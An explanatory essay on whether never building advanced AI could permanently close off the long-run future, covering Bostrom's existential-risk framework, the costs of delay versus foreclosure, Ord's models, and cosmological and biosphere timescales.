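# Could never building advanced AI permanently close off the long-run future of intelligence?

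## What does it mean to say that not building AI could close off the future?

Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that if nobody ever built advanced artificial intelligence, intelligent life from Earth would permanently lose most of its potential. The idea comes from the study of existential risk, which deals with threats to humanity's entire future. Its best-known proponent is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and is more famous for warning that advanced AI might kill everyone. These views are compatible, because building advanced AI could be dangerous and still be necessary for a good long-run future.

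Advanced AI here means AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at it. Several of the people quoted below use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean roughly the same thing as advanced AI.

### A catastrophe that everyone survives

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential catastrophe as one in which intelligent life from Earth either dies out prematurely or survives but suffers a drastic and permanent loss of its potential to develop in desirable ways. The second condition matters most for a world without AI. People could live fairly comfortably for millions of years and still have suffered an existential catastrophe if they had permanently lost the ability to become much more than they are.

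If a billion people can live on Earth for the billion or so years that it stays habitable, they will live 10^18 years in total. Bostrom's lower bound is 10^34 years if biological humans spread through the part of the universe they could reach, and 10^54 if the inhabitants are minds running on computers. Even the smaller of these is about 10^16 times what humanity would have if it never left Earth. The comparison makes sense only if the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when people live them. Bostrom admits that some of the inputs are debatable, but the gaps are so wide that a factor of a thousand hardly matters.

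Technology accounts for the difference between the small figure and the large ones, so Bostrom bases his scheme on "technological maturity", which means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and build computers powerful enough to run emulated brains and wholly artificial minds.

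Bostrom also defines "humanity" more broadly than usual, as Earth-originating intelligent life, where "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Descendants too altered to interbreed with us would still count, and a civilisation of superintelligent machines could count as technologically mature. Another intelligent species that later evolved on Earth would also seem to fit this definition, yet Bostrom treats the premature death of our own kind as a catastrophe even if such a species appears, because it might lack the qualities we have reason to value.

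With these terms in hand he sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. The right-hand column below applies them to a world without advanced AI.

| Class | What happens | How it could follow from never building AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | Some other danger kills everyone during the wait |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | A ban or a collapse holds technology down for good |
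| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed | A mature civilisation could build superintelligence, never does, and wastes most of its potential |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them | No direct route |

The entry under flawed realisation depends on what Bostrom means by a mature civilisation. Such a civilisation must be able to develop and deploy every technology easily and quickly if it decides to, but it does not have to use them all. So a civilisation that had every other capability and could build superintelligence within a few years, but chose never to, would not be stagnating in his sense. A ban that permanently froze technology near its present level would count as stagnation.

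One can also tell whether extinction or stagnation has happened without deciding whether it is bad. Bostrom defines both in purely descriptive terms and says it is not a conceptual truth that an existential catastrophe is bad. Classifying a world without AI as "permanent stagnation" therefore does not show that anyone should regret it.

### Three ways to stagnate

Bostrom divides permanent stagnation into unrecovered collapse, plateauing and recurrent collapse.

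In an unrecovered collapse, civilisation permanently loses much of its economic and technological capability. One might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a total collapse, such as one caused by nuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain what would prevent recovery. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a resource critical to recovery might be gone for good, or that the human gene pool might have degenerated beyond repair. Someone might also have discovered a weapon so easy to make that tiny groups could bring down civilisation, and it might be impossible to eradicate that knowledge.

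A lasting ban on AI would most naturally take the form of plateauing, in which progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above where it stands now, but far below technological maturity. In 2013 Bostrom thought the pace of social and technological change made this look less imminent. But he could imagine a stable world regime that blocked further change and used ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation to make its overthrow impossible.

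Recurrent collapse is a cycle of ruin and rebuilding that lasts a very long time and ends in extinction. It needs an unusually specific cause that is strong enough to bring down global civilisation but too weak to kill everyone. The cause must also recur each time people rebuild to a certain level, whatever they have learned from their predecessors. It would also be statistically surprising to find ourselves in the first cycle if many cycles were typical.

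Bostrom himself points out a difficulty with calling any such pattern "permanent". The longer the period, the likelier the pattern is to break, either upward toward maturity or downward toward ruin and perhaps extinction. If a stagnant world had a 1% chance per century (an invented figure) of breaking out in either direction, then after 100,000 years, a very short time compared with a billion, the chance that it was still stagnant would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

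Humanity is rather unlikely to survive forever without building AI unless lock-in keeps the chance of change close to zero. Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, keeps itself in place for a very long time. Without it, a world that holds off on building AI will probably either build it eventually or die out first.

### Who has made the claim, and how strongly

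The remark people usually quote comes from Bostrom's interview with Florence Read of the online magazine UnHerd, published on 10 November 2023. When Read asked him about the upsides of AI, he replied, in the edited transcript, that "it would be tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence", and that all the paths to really great futures ultimately lead through machine superintelligence.

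*Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes the spoken version at length. In it, Bostrom calls AI "a kind of a portal" that humanity will have to pass through at some point, and he describes in more detail how it might fail to. Fear could stigmatise AI so much that nobody dares say anything good about it. Surveillance, propaganda and censorship could then lock in whatever the orthodoxy is in five or ten years, and humanity would never take the next step.

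He had "started slightly worrying" about a "permafrost", his word for a world in which nobody ever develops AI. He still thought it unlikely, but less so than a year before. He also said that people should be somewhat more concerned about the dangers of AI than they were. Part of his worry about a permafrost was that some other technology, perhaps synthetic biology, would kill everyone while AI went undeveloped. He doubted that civilisation would stay on track for a thousand years if the world resolved to wait that long.

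The headlines gave a different impression of Bostrom's view. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* announced an "about-face", though the same article also reports that he thought concern was still too low and a prohibition unlikely. Jordan Chase-Young wrote in a long tweet that Bostrom regretted focusing on AI risk. That claim had some basis, since Bostrom answered "Yeah" when Read asked whether he regretted the focus. But he then explained that for decades almost nobody had worked on how to control AI, that people now recognised the problem, and that there was less need to add to the concern. The video's title erred in the opposite direction by presenting AI as leading to tyranny.

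In 2025 Bostrom gave another interview, to Adam Ford of the series *Science, Technology & the Future*. Ford's description of it, which appears in Lifeboat's *Nick Bostrom — From Superintelligence to Deep Utopia* (2025), ranks "the risk of locking in negative-value futures for a very long time" alongside the debate over whether AI will destroy us. This description isn't a stronger version of the 2023 remark, because the wording is Ford's and the danger is broader. Humanity could get stuck in a bad future with AI as easily as without it.

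Some of the claim's strongest supporters want to stop AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is campaigning for a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development, but it wrote in its 2024 communications strategy that failing ever to build smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic and would squander a great deal of potential". MIRI wants humanity to build these systems, but only after learning how to do so safely. MIRI's Rob Bensinger had gone further in 2022, in a post that *Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes. He wrote that the institute's leadership thought never building AGI would be the worst catastrophe in history and would lose nearly all of the future's value. He disagreed with Bostrom in 2023 mostly about probabilities, because he thought the world was far more likely to worry too little than too much.

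The commentary puts the chance that humanity holds off indefinitely between 1% and 10%, assuming that AGI is not very hard to build and that civilisation survives the next few decades. It also calls that outcome "far less tragic than everyone dying", which is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's verdict. If never building AI loses nearly all of the future's value, it is nearly as bad as extinction. Ranking it far below extinction requires giving substantial weight to the people now alive, or to a long and modest future on Earth. The broad agreement among these writers should not count for much as evidence, since they belong to one fairly small intellectual circle and share most of their premises.

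### Delay, indefinite pause and foreclosure

Most proposals to hold AI back don't rule it out forever, and some have an end date. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's team that Rodriguez and Cox present in a video, the United States and China strike a verified deal against runaway intelligence explosions, which delays superintelligence until 2040, after a cautious decade.

An indefinite pause has no fixed end date, but it can still end. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call for a treaty of unlimited duration in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yet Bostrom (2026) observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long wait and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

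Not building AI would close off the future if it led to foreclosure, meaning that humanity loses the chance to develop advanced AI and does not regain it while most of the reachable resources remain. Reachable resources are the matter and energy in the region that a spacecraft leaving now could ever get to. Foreclosure can happen without anyone intending it. Bostrom describes a pause that is presented to the public as brief but becomes a "de facto permaban", or that governments keep extending without ever making it permanent. A fifty-year pause may begin with the same treaty and inspectors as one that lasts forever, but it ends in a reopening, which is the return of the chance to develop advanced AI after a ban, stagnation or collapse.

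Advanced AI could arrive very late without the long-run future having been closed off. In 2013 Bostrom called a delay of even several million years "brief" on the scale that concerned him. A thousand-year ban would therefore not close off the future in itself, although it would leave a thousand years for other disasters to happen. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom judges delay on a shorter timescale because he takes a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. For most people now alive, a hundred-year ban might as well be permanent. The paper also discusses in detail how pauses go wrong, but its case for moving quickly does not bear on whether the long-run future is at stake.

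### The chain of conditions

For the absence of advanced AI to close off the future, all of the following have to hold.

1. A great long-run future depends on advanced AI.
2. Humanity does not build it.
3. The chance does not return in time.
4. Nobody else takes it up, whether a later species on Earth or a civilisation from elsewhere.
5. The result is a loss on the values one holds.

Someone can find each of these conditions likely and still have reason to think the conclusion is probably false. If each condition has a 70% chance of holding and they are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.7^5, or about 17%. Even 70% is too high for some of them. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* gives a range of 1% to 10% for conditions 2 and 3 together, and using 5% for that pair lowers the overall probability to below 2%.

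The multiplication is only correct, though, if the conditions are independent, and they are not. For example, Bostrom points out that a global regime tight enough to stop AI everywhere would leave no place where development could continue, so whatever makes a ban effective also makes it hard to undo. This links conditions 2 and 3. Suppose a lax regime and a tight one are equally likely, and that within each regime the two conditions are independent. Each condition has a 10% chance of holding under the lax regime and a 90% chance under the tight one. Each then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those chances gives 25%. The actual chance that both hold is (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) / 2, which is 41%.

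Other links work the opposite way. The more clearly a great future depends on AI, the more tempted people would be to lift a ban, so evidence for condition 1 can count against condition 3. Human extinction during the wait would satisfy condition 3 for our species but leave condition 4 unresolved.

Bostrom argues that even a small probability of existential catastrophe can matter a great deal in practice because the stakes are so large. This reasoning applies both to the probability that never building AI closes off the future and to the probability that AI, once built, causes an existential catastrophe.

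## How much does a delay cost, compared with never?

If a great future depends on advanced AI, each year without it loses some value, and a long pause might seem nearly as bad as a permanent one. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates what humanity loses by settling space later than it could have. The paper is about technology in general and barely covers AI, so its estimates apply to AI only if large-scale space settlement depends on AI.

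### Ten trillion lives a second

Stars are already burning with nobody to use their energy. Bostrom measures the loss by the number of people who could have lived on that energy. He counts only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, because alien civilisations are more likely to have settled much of a larger region first.

Bostrom assumes that the supercluster contains about 10^13 stars, and that advanced nanotechnology could extract 10^42 computing operations per second from each. That makes 10^55 operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, and simulating enough of its surroundings for a normal life adds little. The supercluster could therefore run 10^55 / 10^17 = 10^38 human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so this comes to roughly 3 ×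 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

For readers who doubt that a computer could host a person, he offers a lower bound. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion (10^13) lives.

The two figures differ by a factor of about 10^15. Bostrom also cites an estimate of 10^46 lives per century, based on the rate at which entropy increases, but he doesn't rely on it because no known technology could use all of that lost entropy.

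On these numbers alone, bringing settlement forward by one second seems to do more good than almost anything else a person could do. This assumes that the lives would be worth living and that their value can be added together, though some moral views deny that possible lives count in this way.

### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays anyone could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades.

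To see where this comes from, suppose that a settled supercluster would produce the same value v every year for T years, and that humanity has a probability P of ever settling it. The expected value of the future is then P × v × T. A delay of d years costs P × v × d, and raising the probability by an amount Δ gains Δ × v × T. The two balance when

Δ / P = d / T

The annual value v cancels out, so the result is the same whether each second is worth 10^13 lives or 10^29. If T is a billion years and P is close to 1, one percentage point of P balances a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom says "over" 10 million, which fits, since galaxies last for more than a billion years. A lower P also raises the figure. If humanity had only a 50% chance of ever settling the supercluster, one percentage point would balance a delay of 20 million years.

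On the same assumptions, a 20-year delay loses 20 / 10^9 of the total, or 2 parts in 100 million. Even on the biological estimate, that is about 2 × 10^22 lives, more than a trillion times the number of people now alive. But never getting there would be as bad as 50 million such delays, so a change of 0.000002 percentage points in the chance of ever getting there would matter as much as the 20-year delay.

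On this view, delay matters almost entirely through its effect on the chance that humanity never settles space. If a 20-year pause on AI raised or lowered that chance by one in a million, the resulting harm or benefit would be 50 times the direct loss from the delay. Nobody can predict the effects of a treaty anywhere near that precisely, so this calculation isn't enough to decide whether a pause would be good. It does show that the lives lost during the pause are a poor reason to oppose one. Equally, someone who defends a pause because 20 years is negligible on a cosmic scale still has to explain how the pause would affect the chance of never settling space.

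Many writers use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, though Bostrom meant the loss from delay, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on the term. The entry recommends "astronomical stakes" for the loss from extinction. It also cites the researcher Paul Christiano, who reasoned that because the universe is about 10 billion years old, we shouldn't expect its resources to lose more than about one part in 10 billion of their value each year. At that rate, a decade's delay loses a billionth of the total value. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade carries an expected loss of a thousandth, which is a million times as much.

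All of this assumes an impersonal view, on which possible future lives count as much as existing ones. In the 2003 paper Bostrom says that someone with a person-affecting view can't simply put safety first, because they also need people alive today to survive long enough to benefit from space settlement. He thought it unreasonable to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs arriving in time below about 1%, and the benefit to those who lived to see them could be vast. Someone with this view would therefore have to weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of them dying in a catastrophe.

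That explains how Bostrom could argue in 2026 for moving fairly quickly without retracting what he wrote in 2003. In a footnote to the later paper, he repeats that, from an impersonal standpoint, even very long delays could be best if they reduce existential risk. When he posted the paper to a forum, he said he had planned to analyse the timing from that standpoint too, but had left it for future work "which might never get done".

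### What if value does not accrue evenly?

The exchange rate assumes that a settled universe produces equal value every year. The philosopher Toby Ord offers a way to test this assumption in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter of *Essays on longtermism* (2025). He plots the value humanity achieves at each moment from now until its end, so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future. This method requires value to be at least roughly measurable and to belong to particular times, so it would not suit someone who cares about the average welfare of everyone who ever lives.

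What Ord calls an "advancement" shifts the whole curve to the left, so that humanity reaches every later stage a little sooner. A delay shifts it to the right. Suppose humanity will end on a fixed date whatever it does, perhaps because its last star burns out. A delay of d years then adds d years at roughly today's level of value, v_0, and removes the last d years, at the final level, v_end. The cost is

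(v_end − v_0) × d

This formula does not include the length of the future or the shape of the curve between its two ends. A one-year delay therefore loses the same amount whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, provided it reaches the same final level. As a share of the whole, the loss shrinks as the future gets longer.

If today's value is negligible compared with the final level, the share lost is d / T multiplied by the ratio of the final level to the average level. When value accrues evenly, that ratio is 1, which gives Bostrom's result. Ord suggests that value might instead grow with the cube of time, as civilisation spreads through space. The final level would then be four times the average, and a 20-year delay would lose 8 parts in 100 million. He says growth with the square of time may be a better model if each new place supplies a fixed stock of materials that people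 use up. The loss would then be 6 parts in 100 million.

If value instead grew exponentially, at 2% a year until a fixed end, a 20-year delay would lose 1 − 1.02^−20, or about a third, of all value. Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially over such long periods. His doubt is reasonable, because at 2% a year value would multiply by about 10^86 in the first 10,000 years.

A delay could also lose more if value over time has a high, narrow peak. Ord points out that Bostrom had in mind a delay to civilisation's build-up but not to its long decline as the stars burn out. The loss then depends on the level of value at the peak. If the peak were 1,000 times the average, a 20-year delay would lose 2 parts in 100,000 of the total value. A patient civilisation might have no such peak early on, because it might collect resources and save them until it could use energy more efficiently. By starting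 late, it would then lose only the resources that had moved out of reach in the meantime, and astronomers can estimate how fast that happens.

For a 20-year delay to be as bad as one percentage point of existential risk, each year of delay would have to destroy 0.05% of the future's value. That is half a million times the rate implied by Bostrom's assumptions. The rate could be that high if civilisation had only about 2,000 good years before a fixed end.

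It could also happen if one discounts the future, giving less weight to value simply because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, delaying a constant stream of value by 20 years reduces its present value by about 18%. Bostrom says the loss could still be enormous with some discounting, but the exchange rate clearly could not hold at 1% a year. Ord rejects this kind of discounting because he thinks people matter equally whenever they live.

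### When the end moves too

Bringing progress forward gains nothing if it brings humanity's end forward by the same amount. Ord makes this argument at more length in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024). He imagines a technology that, once discovered, soon leads to human extinction. If humanity reaches every stage a year sooner, it also discovers that technology a year sooner, so it loses a year at today's level of value and gains no extra year at the end.

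In such a world, a one-year delay is worth an extra year of life as it is now, which is a benefit as long as life today is good on balance. Whether progress brings the end closer depends on what causes the end. In the Forethought essay, Ord lists the death of the sun and natural disasters such as asteroid impacts as causes with a fixed date. He says faster progress could bring others sooner, including nuclear war, the premature exhaustion of resources and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence. He doesn't say which group is more likely.

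For the astronomical comparison, though, even a small chance that the end date is fixed makes delay a net loss in expectation. If f is the probability that it is fixed, the expected loss from a one-year delay is f × v_end − v_0, which is positive whenever f exceeds v_0 / v_end. If the final years are ten times as good as the present, f has to exceed 10%. If they are 10^13 times as good, roughly the ratio of Bostrom's 10^23 biological humans to the present population, f only has to exceed one in ten trillion. On these numbers, the possibility that the end would move reduces the expected loss from delay but does not make delay good in itself.

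These formulas leave out any danger that humanity faces while it waits. Ord acknowledges that moving progress forward by a year could be worthwhile, even if later dangers also arrive sooner, if it means skipping a year of present risk. In that case, a one-year delay would add a year of present risk. With the wiki entry's illustrative risk of 0.1% per decade, 20 more years would reduce the future's expected value by about 0.2%, which is 100,000 times the direct loss from the delay.

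### How delay compares with other changes

Ord compares advancements with several other changes to the curve. The table shows their effects when the end date is fixed. T is the length of humanity's future and v_avg is its average level of value.

| Change | What happens | Effect on total value |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Humanity reaches every stage d years sooner | (v_end − v_0) × d |
| Speed-up | All progress runs s times as fast from now on | (v_end − v_avg) × (1 − 1/s) × T |
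| Gain | Value rises by a fixed amount g at every moment | g × T |
| Enhancement | Value becomes k times as high at every moment | (k − 1) × v_avg × T |
| Lower near-term existential risk | The chance of survival becomes q times as high | (q − 1) × v_avg × T |

Of these changes, only an advancement has an effect that doesn't grow with the length of the future. In Ord's example of reducing near-term risk, the chance of survival rises from 80% to 81%, which raises the expected value of the future by 1.25%. If humanity has a million years ahead and value stays near a high plateau for most of that time, advancing progress by one year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. Ord thinks that improvement would be much easier to achieve, and suggests that a full year's advancement might take something like the entire effort of everyone alive for a year.

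If a great future depends on AI, never building it removes most of the future's total value (v_avg × T), whereas a delay of d years removes only d years of that value.

Ord warns that what looks like a permanent speed-up may be an advancement, because it would have happened later anyway. He thinks this is probably true of agriculture, which began independently in at least five parts of the world. The phonetic alphabet, however, appeared only once. A ban on AI raises the same question. If many groups could build advanced AI and one of them eventually would, a ban only delays it, even if the ban was meant to be permanent.

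Never building advanced AI could also turn out to be only a delay. Suppose humanity could reach technological maturity in 100 years with advanced AI and in 10,000 years without it. Provided humanity survived the longer wait, even never building AI would lose only 9,900 years out of a billion, or about one part in 100,000.

As Ord uses the terms, an advancement or delay shifts every kind of progress together, whereas a pause on AI would hold back one technology while biotechnology, weapons and political institutions continued to change. Ord thinks that changing the balance between kinds of progress could matter far more than moving all of them forward or back, because it can alter the level of existential risk or the values that eventually become locked in. Twenty years without new AI could leave humanity safer if people used the time to build better defences against other dangers, or less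 safe if new weapons arrived before those defences.

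## How long do the resources of the universe stay within reach?

Several physical processes, which run at very different speeds, determine how much is lost by starting late. The expansion of space carries galaxies away, stars burn their fuel, and the Sun slowly brightens until nothing can live on Earth.

### Why galaxies slip away for good

The space between galaxies is growing. Gravity holds our galaxy and the 54 others in its Local Group together, but everything beyond the group is receding. Astronomers have found that the expansion is speeding up, and they attribute this to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills all of space. If the expansion were slowing down instead, a spacecraft could eventually reach any galaxy it set out for.

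In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) works out what this means for travel, using the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, in which the density of dark energy never changes and cosmic distances eventually double every 12 billion years. Suppose they already did, and that someone sends out a beam of light today. On a map of the galaxies as they are spaced now, the beam crosses about 8.7 billion light years in the first 12 billion years. Cosmic distances have then doubled, so the beam crosses only 4.3 billion light years of the map in the next 12 billion years, and 2.2 billion in the 12 billion after that. The amount crossed keeps halving, so the total never exceeds 17.3 billion light years. Nothing that leaves today could ever reach a galaxy that is now farther away than that.

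The real limit is 16.5 billion light years, because space is currently expanding a little faster than in this example. The reachable universe is the sphere with that radius. It holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can see, and these contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. That is at least 100 million times as many stars as Bostrom counted in the Virgo Supercluster.

The radius of the reachable universe is 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year each year. Because volume varies with the cube of the radius, the share of the volume lost each year is 3 / (16.5 × 10^9), or roughly one part in 5 billion. This amounts to three galaxies a year.

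Paul Christiano guessed from the age of the universe that one part in 10 billion is lost each year, which was therefore too low by only a factor of two. A 20-year delay would lose 4 parts in a billion, a fifth of the loss calculated earlier for value that accrues evenly over a billion years. The reachable volume takes about 50 million years to shrink by 1%, about five times the delay that Bostrom weighed against one percentage point of existential risk.

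Spacecraft travelling at 10% of the speed of light can reach only a tenth as far as light can, and so a thousandth of the volume. But the share of the reachable volume lost by waiting is almost the same for any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster. Going from 50% to 51% of the speed of light would add about 6% to the reachable volume, which is as much as would be lost by waiting 300 million years.

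After 10 billion years, about 80% of the galaxies now reachable will be out of reach, and after about 150 billion years only the Local Group will remain reachable.

### How fast stars burn

The stars of the reachable universe together give off about 4 × 10^46 watts. Producing that much light would require converting the entire mass of seven million Suns into energy every year, which is a tiny fraction of the stars' total mass.

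Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) estimate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a star loses only about 0.07% of its mass by shining over its whole life. They assume that a star like the Sun lives for 10 billion years, so each year it uses one part in 10 billion of its fuel and turns about 7 parts in 100 trillion of its mass into light.

How much wasted starlight matters depends on how a civilisation can get energy. If it can only collect starlight, it needs the stars' remaining fuel, which they burn about half as fast as galaxies move out of reach. If it can get energy out of matter in other ways, it can largely ignore the wasted light. Ord gives the example of dropping matter into a black hole. The matter heats up as it spirals in and radiates 5.7% of its mass, more than 80 times the share a star radiates in its lifetime. A civilisation that could do this would lose about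 3,000 times as much mass through the expansion of space as through starlight.

Ord puts the end of star formation between 1 and 100 trillion years from now, and the smallest stars can burn for trillions of years. Sandberg and colleagues say that star formation dies out over 1 to 10 billion years. The estimates may describe different stages, since galaxies could form most of their stars early and then continue slowly. The difference has little effect on a civilisation that leaves within the next billion years. Travelling at close to the speed of light, it would get to half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion, when many stars would still be burning.

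### How long Earth stays habitable

In about 5 billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant and probably swallow Earth. Long before that, its growing brightness will threaten plants.

Weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air when rainwater carries the gas into reactions with rock, and volcanoes put it back. If weathering speeds up a lot in warm conditions, a brighter Sun will reduce the carbon dioxide in the air. This keeps the planet cool but eventually starves plants, which need the gas to grow. If weathering hardly responds to temperature, the carbon dioxide stays and the plants die of heat instead.

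Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, trace estimates of how long plants will survive back to a 1982 paper by Lovelock and Whitfield, who estimated 100 million years. They assumed that the biosphere would end when carbon dioxide fell to 150 parts per million, the level at which they expected most plants to fail. In 1992, Caldeira and Kasting pointed out that some plants, including maize and sugar cane, could survive at 10 parts per million, which raised the estimate to 900 million years. Most later estimates have stayed close to that figure.

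Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, argued that heat will kill land plants, but not for another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years. They relied on recent data suggesting that weathering responds only weakly to temperature. In their model, the fall in carbon dioxide slows and temporarily reverses. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, added weathering on the sea floor and random changes in volcanic gas. They found that strong sea-floor weathering could shorten the time land plants have left, but that it would probably still exceed a billion years. The second paper extends the model of the first and shares two of its authors, so it isn't an independent check.

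Haqq-Misra and Wolf provide a better one, because they used a three-dimensional climate model. It shows less warming from a brighter Sun than the simple models behind most earlier estimates. They ran both extremes:

| Assumption | What ends plant life | When |
|---|---|---|
| Weathering responds strongly to heat | Carbon dioxide falls below 10 parts per million | 1.35 billion years |
| The same, but some plants survive on less | Carbon dioxide falls below 1 part per million | 1.84 billion years |
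| Weathering responds weakly to heat | Temperatures pass 50 °C, too hot for most land plants | 1.68 billion years |
| The same, but the hardiest plants hold on | Temperatures pass 65 °C, too hot for all land plants | 1.87 billion years |

The oceans could disappear before the plants do. Climate models put their loss between 1.1 and 2.19 billion years away, and if the lowest figure is right, plants won't last as long as the longer estimates suggest. People would also struggle to survive well before the last plants died, since those plants would face temperatures far above today's average of about 15 °C. These estimates assume that nobody intervenes, and Haqq-Misra and Wolf think that technology or evolution could let life last longer. Between one and two billion years seems a fair summary of how long life could last without intervention.

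### What is lost by waiting

The table below puts these rates side by side. The column on Earth uses the range from 1.35 to 1.87 billion years.

| Wait | Reachable galaxies lost | Fuel burned by a Sun-like star | Mass such a star turns into light | Share of Earth's habitable future used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 2 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 7 in a trillion | 5 to 7 in 100 million |
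| 10,000 years | 2 in a million | 1 in a million | 7 in 10 billion | 5 to 7 in a million |
| 1 million years | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 7 in 100 million | 5 to 7 in 10,000 |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 | 7 in 100,000 | 53% to 74% |

Even after a wait of a million years, the loss in every column is less than a thousandth. A ban lasting a century, or even ten thousand years, would therefore do negligible physical damage to the long-run future, and this conclusion doesn't depend on precise figures. The losses become serious only when the wait approaches a billion years, and by then the share of Earth's habitable time lost will be much larger than the share of reachable galaxies lost.

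### What if dark energy is weakening?

The column for galaxies assumes that dark energy stays constant. Doubt about that has grown since 2024, mainly because of evidence from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona.

Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart, about 500 million light years today. Astronomers can work out how fast space has expanded by measuring how large this spacing appears at different distances, and so at different times in the past. Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *DESI DR2 Results II*, did this with three years of observations covering more than 14 million galaxies and quasars, which are very bright galactic centres.

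Taken alone, their measurements fit constant dark energy well. But they disagree mildly with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and the disagreement shrinks if dark energy changes over time. The combined data favour changing dark energy at 3.1 sigma. If dark energy were constant and all the errors were correctly estimated, a result that extreme would turn up by chance about once in 500 tries.

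Adding exploding stars, which give a separate measure of distance, produces a result of 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which catalogue of explosions one uses. Chance alone would produce a result at least this strong between about one time in 200 and one time in 37,000. This wide spread is a reason for caution, because the strength of the result depends on data that astronomers have not yet reconciled. Abdul Karim and colleagues acknowledge that an unknown error in one of the datasets could be responsible.

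More data have strengthened the case somewhat. Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, a Czech news report, gives 2.6 sigma for DESI's first-year data combined with the microwave background, and 3.1 sigma for the three-year data. Both are below the 5 sigma physicists usually require to claim a discovery.

The evidence reported in 2026 is mixed. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a new result shifts part of the evidence back toward constant dark energy. But *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard model either, although a poor fit can have causes other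 than changing dark energy. DESI's full five-year analysis, with about three times as many objects, should appear in 2027. For now, weakening dark energy is a serious possibility, but the apparent weakening could still turn out to be an error.

What it would do to the reachable universe depends on a quantity called w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density.

- If w is exactly −1, dark energy is constant and the limit is 16.5 billion light years.
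- If w stays between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates. There is still a limit, but it lies farther out.
- If w stays above −1/3, the expansion stops accelerating and there is no limit to how many galaxies a civilisation could reach.
- If w stays below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, in what cosmologists call a Big Rip.

The results are fairly sensitive to w. With a constant w of −0.9 and Ord's other values, the reachable radius is about 19 billion light years, the number of reachable galaxies rises by about 60%, and the yearly loss falls to about one part in 6.5 billion.

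DESI's data favour a w that changes. The usual formula is

w = w_0 + w_a × (1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today, w_0 is the present value of w and w_a describes how it changes. The best fit has w_0 above −1 and w_a below zero, so w has been rising and dark energy is now thinning out as space expands. If one extends the formula into the future, w rises without limit. With invented values of −0.8 for both w_0 and w_a, it would pass −1/3 once cosmic distances had grown by 58%. But nobody should trust this as a forecast, because the formula is only a convenient way to describe the past.

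If dark energy faded for good, there would be no limit to the number of reachable galaxies, but Ord doubts that the usable resources would be infinite. Most matter may have decayed before anyone could reach the most distant galaxies, and other civilisations would probably have settled many of them.

Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that the expansion reverses and the universe collapses in a Big Crunch. The universe would then have a fixed end, and a late start would leave less time before it. If there is no collapse and the DESI result holds up, weaker dark energy means that waiting loses fewer galaxies than the table shows.

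### Would it pay to wait for a colder universe?

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković argued that an advanced civilisation should put off using its resources for more than a trillion years. They suggested that we see no aliens because old civilisations may have already gathered what they need and are lying dormant until the universe cools. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

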